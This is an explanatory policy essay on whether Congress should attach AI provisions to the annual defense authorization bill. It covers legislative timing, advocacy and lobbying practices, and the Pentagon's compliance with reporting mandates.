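People who support an AI proposal may still object to putting it in the defense bill. Those who favor this route argue that the bill passes almost every year and that Congress can strengthen a weak provision later. Critics object that leaders settle the final text in private, that proposals are narrowed to fit the Pentagon, and that unrelated additions endanger a law the armed forces need. The record supports using the bill for military AI and for civilian proposals that the responsible committees have already examined, but offers much less support for adding text that first appears in the last weeks.

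### Passing now and strengthening later

Congress can pass a stand-alone AI law, as it did in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But that bill had hardly any opponents. None of the stand-alone bills on nuclear launch, autonomous weapons or testing before release has become law, so the realistic alternative to a weak section in the defense act is usually no law.

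Some evidence suggests that members strengthen provisions later. Negotiators dropped the limits on American investment in Chinese technology from the fiscal 2024 act, and Congress enacted a version two years later. The statement of policy on nuclear weapons became law in 2024, and the Senate committee proposed a ban in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) reports that lawmakers also used the fiscal 2027 bill to press the Defense Department to carry out the previous year's purchasing reforms.

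But each step takes a year or more, and AI developers replace their leading models faster than that. Later bills can also undo earlier ones. Field lists sections in the fiscal 2027 texts that would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements and repeal dozens of older provisions.

Cooperation between the parties is a weaker argument for using the defense bill than it was. The Senate committee approved its fiscal 2026 bill 26 to 1 and its fiscal 2027 bill 18 to 9, with only four Democrats in favor. Still, the committee's Republican majority agreed to include Democratic language on autonomous weapons in its draft, which would be hard to imagine in most other committees this year.

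### Little time to read the final text

In 2024 the negotiators published their compromise on December 7, and the House voted on it on December 11. In 2025 the House had three days. The Center for AI Policy put the length of the 2024 text at 1,800 pages, so a member would have had to read 450 pages a day to finish it before the vote.

The early stages are not very open either. Six of the Senate committee's seven subcommittees drafted their parts of the fiscal 2026 bill in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

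Still, few of the AI sections that became law were new to people who followed the subject. The section on the Pentagon's AGI committee, for example, largely follows a bill that Mike Rounds introduced more than four months before the final text came out. The objection is stronger when neither chamber has passed the language, as with the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws, whose text apparently never became public.

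A provision may not survive even if both chambers agree on it. The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2027 would both make it easier for the military to repair its own equipment, but Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House committee, cast doubt on the reform's chances during the talks, according to Defense Daily. A different version had failed the year before.

### Proposals that shrink

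Sponsors often narrow a proposal to the Defense Department so that fewer committees have to approve it, but this limits its reach. The ban on DeepSeek, for example, leaves out most civilian agencies. A defense act can still cover the whole government, as the earlier Huawei ban did.

The bill's military focus does not explain every setback for AI proposals. The 2023 proposal on nuclear launch concerned only the armed forces, yet it was weakened from a spending ban to a statement of policy. Its sponsors probably lacked support for anything stronger, and using a different bill would not have solved that.

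The defense act can only authorize spending. The money comes from separate appropriations acts, so Congress can create an AI office in the defense act and then not fund its staff.

### The argument for a "clean" bill

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress in Townhall on November 17 to pass a "clean NDAA", meaning one without the proposed controls on AI chips. Part of his case concerns the controls themselves. He cites the satellite rules, a bad policy that took 14 years to loosen, which is a good reason to give chip controls an end date, whichever bill contains them.

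The other part is the risk to the defense bill. If the bill failed, the military could lose, for example, its authority to pay many enlistment and reenlistment bonuses, which expires on December 31 each year unless Congress renews it.

So far, though, AI provisions have not put the bill in much danger. In 2025 party leaders dropped both the GAIN AI Act and the override of state laws, and the defense bill became law five days earlier in December than the previous year's. Senate Democrats blocked the fiscal 2027 bill in July over the Iran war and spending levels. When an AI provision threatens the final vote, negotiators normally remove it. The chip controls could be harder to remove this year because leaders of both parties have spoken in favor of them. If Trump objected after both chambers had voted, Congress would have only days to respond.

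Business groups don't generally want a defense bill free of unrelated measures. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated October 6, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported adding a measure against organized retail theft and extending the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods. Neither proposal has much more to do with the armed forces than AI chips do.

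### Committees with the expertise

Critics say the defense bill lets sponsors bypass the committees that know the subject. But those committees' leaders can usually keep a section out without holding a hearing or a vote, as Ted Cruz probably did with the testing institute.

The stronger criticism is that these committees improve the texts they work on. In January 2026, weeks after negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Brian Mast's chip bill by 42 to 2. Members adopted a revised text that drew on technical advice from the Trump administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By contrast, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an antitrust amendment to the defense bill that referred to a section that did not exist.

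But Mast's bill had not become law eleven months after that vote, and its supporters turned to the defense act. A sensible sequence would be for the expert committee to debate and amend a proposal before it gets a final vote as part of the defense bill. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could not have followed that sequence this year because neither House committee that received their bill had voted on it.

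### How advocacy groups work on the bill

Groups that want a provision in the bill write legislative text, or at least a precise request, and take it to committee staff in the winter or spring, before the committees have a draft. With Honor, for example, published its submissions for the fiscal 2027 Senate bill. Finished text matters because staff have little time. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by one of his former employees.

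Next, the group needs a sponsor, preferably a member of an Armed Services Committee, who can offer an amendment in committee or ask the chair to include the text. Of the three champions Encode names for the fiscal 2025 nuclear provision, only Sara Jacobs sat on either committee. The group also tries to get similar language into both chambers' bills, because a section in only one, like the GAIN AI Act, is easier to drop. Americans for Responsible Innovation traces the Pentagon's AGI committee to section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill, and says it helped shape both sections.

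Groups usually send letters later, when they want to show that a proposal has unexpected supporters, as with the 2024 letter on the testing institute. The Chamber addressed its October letter to the four members who lead the final talks. After the act passes, groups tell their donors and the public what they achieved.

### What business asked for

Some of the Chamber's requests would directly affect AI developers. It supports section 1706 of the House bill, which would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, due to expire this month, through 2035. If Congress let the act lapse, developers would lose some legal protection for warning one another about attacks.

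The Chamber opposes sections in both bills that would by default give the government broad rights in software and technical data that contractors deliver. These "government purpose rights" let the department share the material with other contractors for government work. The Chamber says a company that wanted tighter control would have to prove its entitlement with clear and convincing evidence.

Field's comparison suggests that the choice between the two versions matters for AI. The Senate rule would cover only noncommercial products and services, so a model that a developer also sells to the public should fall outside it. The House rule would cover all computer software under a contract, and a developer could reasonably ask whether that includes a model's weights. If it does, more companies might hold the weights, and each would have to protect them from theft.

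The Chamber also wants negotiators to drop a Senate limit on stock buybacks and dividends for defense contractors, which it says would drive companies out of defense work.

### Lobbying money and the Center for AI Policy

Organizations that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports once their activity passes certain thresholds. In 2024 the Chamber disclosed about $76 million in lobbying spending, OpenAI about $1.8 million, Anthropic about $720,000 and Nvidia about $640,000. The Chamber's total covers every subject it works on, so it spent far less on AI.

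Filers report one total for each quarter and list the bills they discussed. They don't have to give an amount for each bill, identify the members they met or say which side they took. It is therefore unclear how much Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy or the companies spent on any defense act.

The Center for AI Policy closed before it could see the outcome of the five requests it had made for the fiscal 2026 act. In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the group would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found new funding, and it found none. Its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, described the projects staff had finished in their "last normal week".

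In the essay, the former employee blames the closure partly on the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and partly on donors who prefer research to advocacy. The former employee also asks readers to donate to similar work, which is a reason for some caution about the criticism of donors. The essay's account of the group's influence is more modest than most. Staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in two years, about four a week, and offices accepted their edits to three draft bills, but the former employee writes that "we don't really know" whether all this made a difference.

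### Checking claims of influence

Outsiders can check parts of a group's claim to have influenced the bill. The public versions show whether a section was in the House text, the Senate text or both, and comparing them with the group's earlier draft may reveal copied wording. But outsiders can't easily confirm that the group changed a member's mind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says it "directly advocated" for the fiscal 2026 security requirements for contractors, which is easy to believe but reveals little about its effect. Its claim that it helped the section on assessing AI models survive the final talks is harder to test. That would be impressive if someone had tried to remove the section, but the joint explanatory statement does not record private attempts to remove provisions, so a committee staffer would have to confirm it.

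A match between a group's request and the enacted text is also weak evidence that the group persuaded Congress. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress partly granted the Center for AI Policy's request for testing standards, but the group had already closed by then, and other groups and the department's own staff had wanted similar standards.

Groups also have a reason to exaggerate what a provision does, as Encode did when it presented the nuclear statement of policy as a guarantee of human control. Readers can correct such claims by reading the provision.

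### Whether the department delivers its reports

Much of the AI legislation Congress has enacted orders the Defense Department to plan, study and report, so its value depends heavily on whether the department obeys. No one has a reliable figure for how often the department's reports arrive late or not at all. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *DOD Should Collect More Stakeholder Input and Performance Data* (2022) that the department did not consistently track whether its reports were on time.

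About two-thirds of the active requirements have no fixed due date because some other event triggers them. For example, the department must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the review of an autonomous weapon. If the committees receive no notice, they cannot tell from that alone whether the department granted no waiver or failed to report one.

The number of new reporting requirements is also a problem. It rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO. The department's legislative office needed three to six months to find the requirements in each year's laws and assign them. At that pace, the 120 days Congress allowed in the fiscal 2024 act for a plan to protect AI models could have run out before the responsible office received the assignment. Individual offices often avoid this delay by searching the law themselves, and the Armed Services Committees have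 begun sending the department lists of what they require.

The Brennan Center (2023), a law and policy institute, obtained a 2019 report on the problem in which the department compared the search for reporting orders to an "Easter egg hunt" through at least 4,000 pages a year. Katherine Yon Ebright, a lawyer at the center, told Federal News Network that many reports seem to go unused and that Congress should request them more selectively.

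The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compares 3,297 reporting mandates across the government with 1,057 reports in a public collection. Agencies may have sent other reports to Congress without depositing copies, and the law does not require a deposit for every report, according to GovInfo's *About Congressionally Mandated Reports*. The share of mandates that agencies ignored could therefore be lower than the two-thirds these figures suggest. The coalition's software also initially missed 47 mandates because of the way the government had typeset six pages.

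One measure does suggest that the department became slower. GAO (2025) found that the department's average time to comment on GAO's draft reports rose by about 23 percent between December 2022 and November 2024. Commenting on drafts is a different task from writing a report for Congress, but the delays made some of GAO's own reports to Congress late.

### What members can do about it

Members of Congress usually begin with letters and hearings, and a senator can also delay a Defense Department nominee's confirmation. These steps depend on officials caring about their relations with Congress, which were poor in 2026. In September, Republican and Democratic senators accused a senior Pentagon official of being opaque about military priorities, according to PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026).

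Withholding money is a stronger tool. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would withhold 75 percent of the travel funds for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he submits several investigations of civilian deaths, including one into the school strike in Iran (AP, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The House committee's version would withhold only 25 percent, according to Copp and Robertson's *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack*.

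If the office spent its travel money evenly from October 1, it would reach the Senate's limit at the end of December, about when the act normally becomes law. It would reach the House's limit around July 1.

Congress already tried a limit like this in the fiscal 2026 act, and it is unclear whether Hegseth came close to the threshold. Senators were still asking for the unedited boat strike videos six months later. A stronger approach would be to withhold money the department urgently wants, such as part of the budget for buying new models, until it delivers its overdue AI reports. Congress could also require the department to publish a list of the reports it has delivered, so that people outside the committees could see which are missing.
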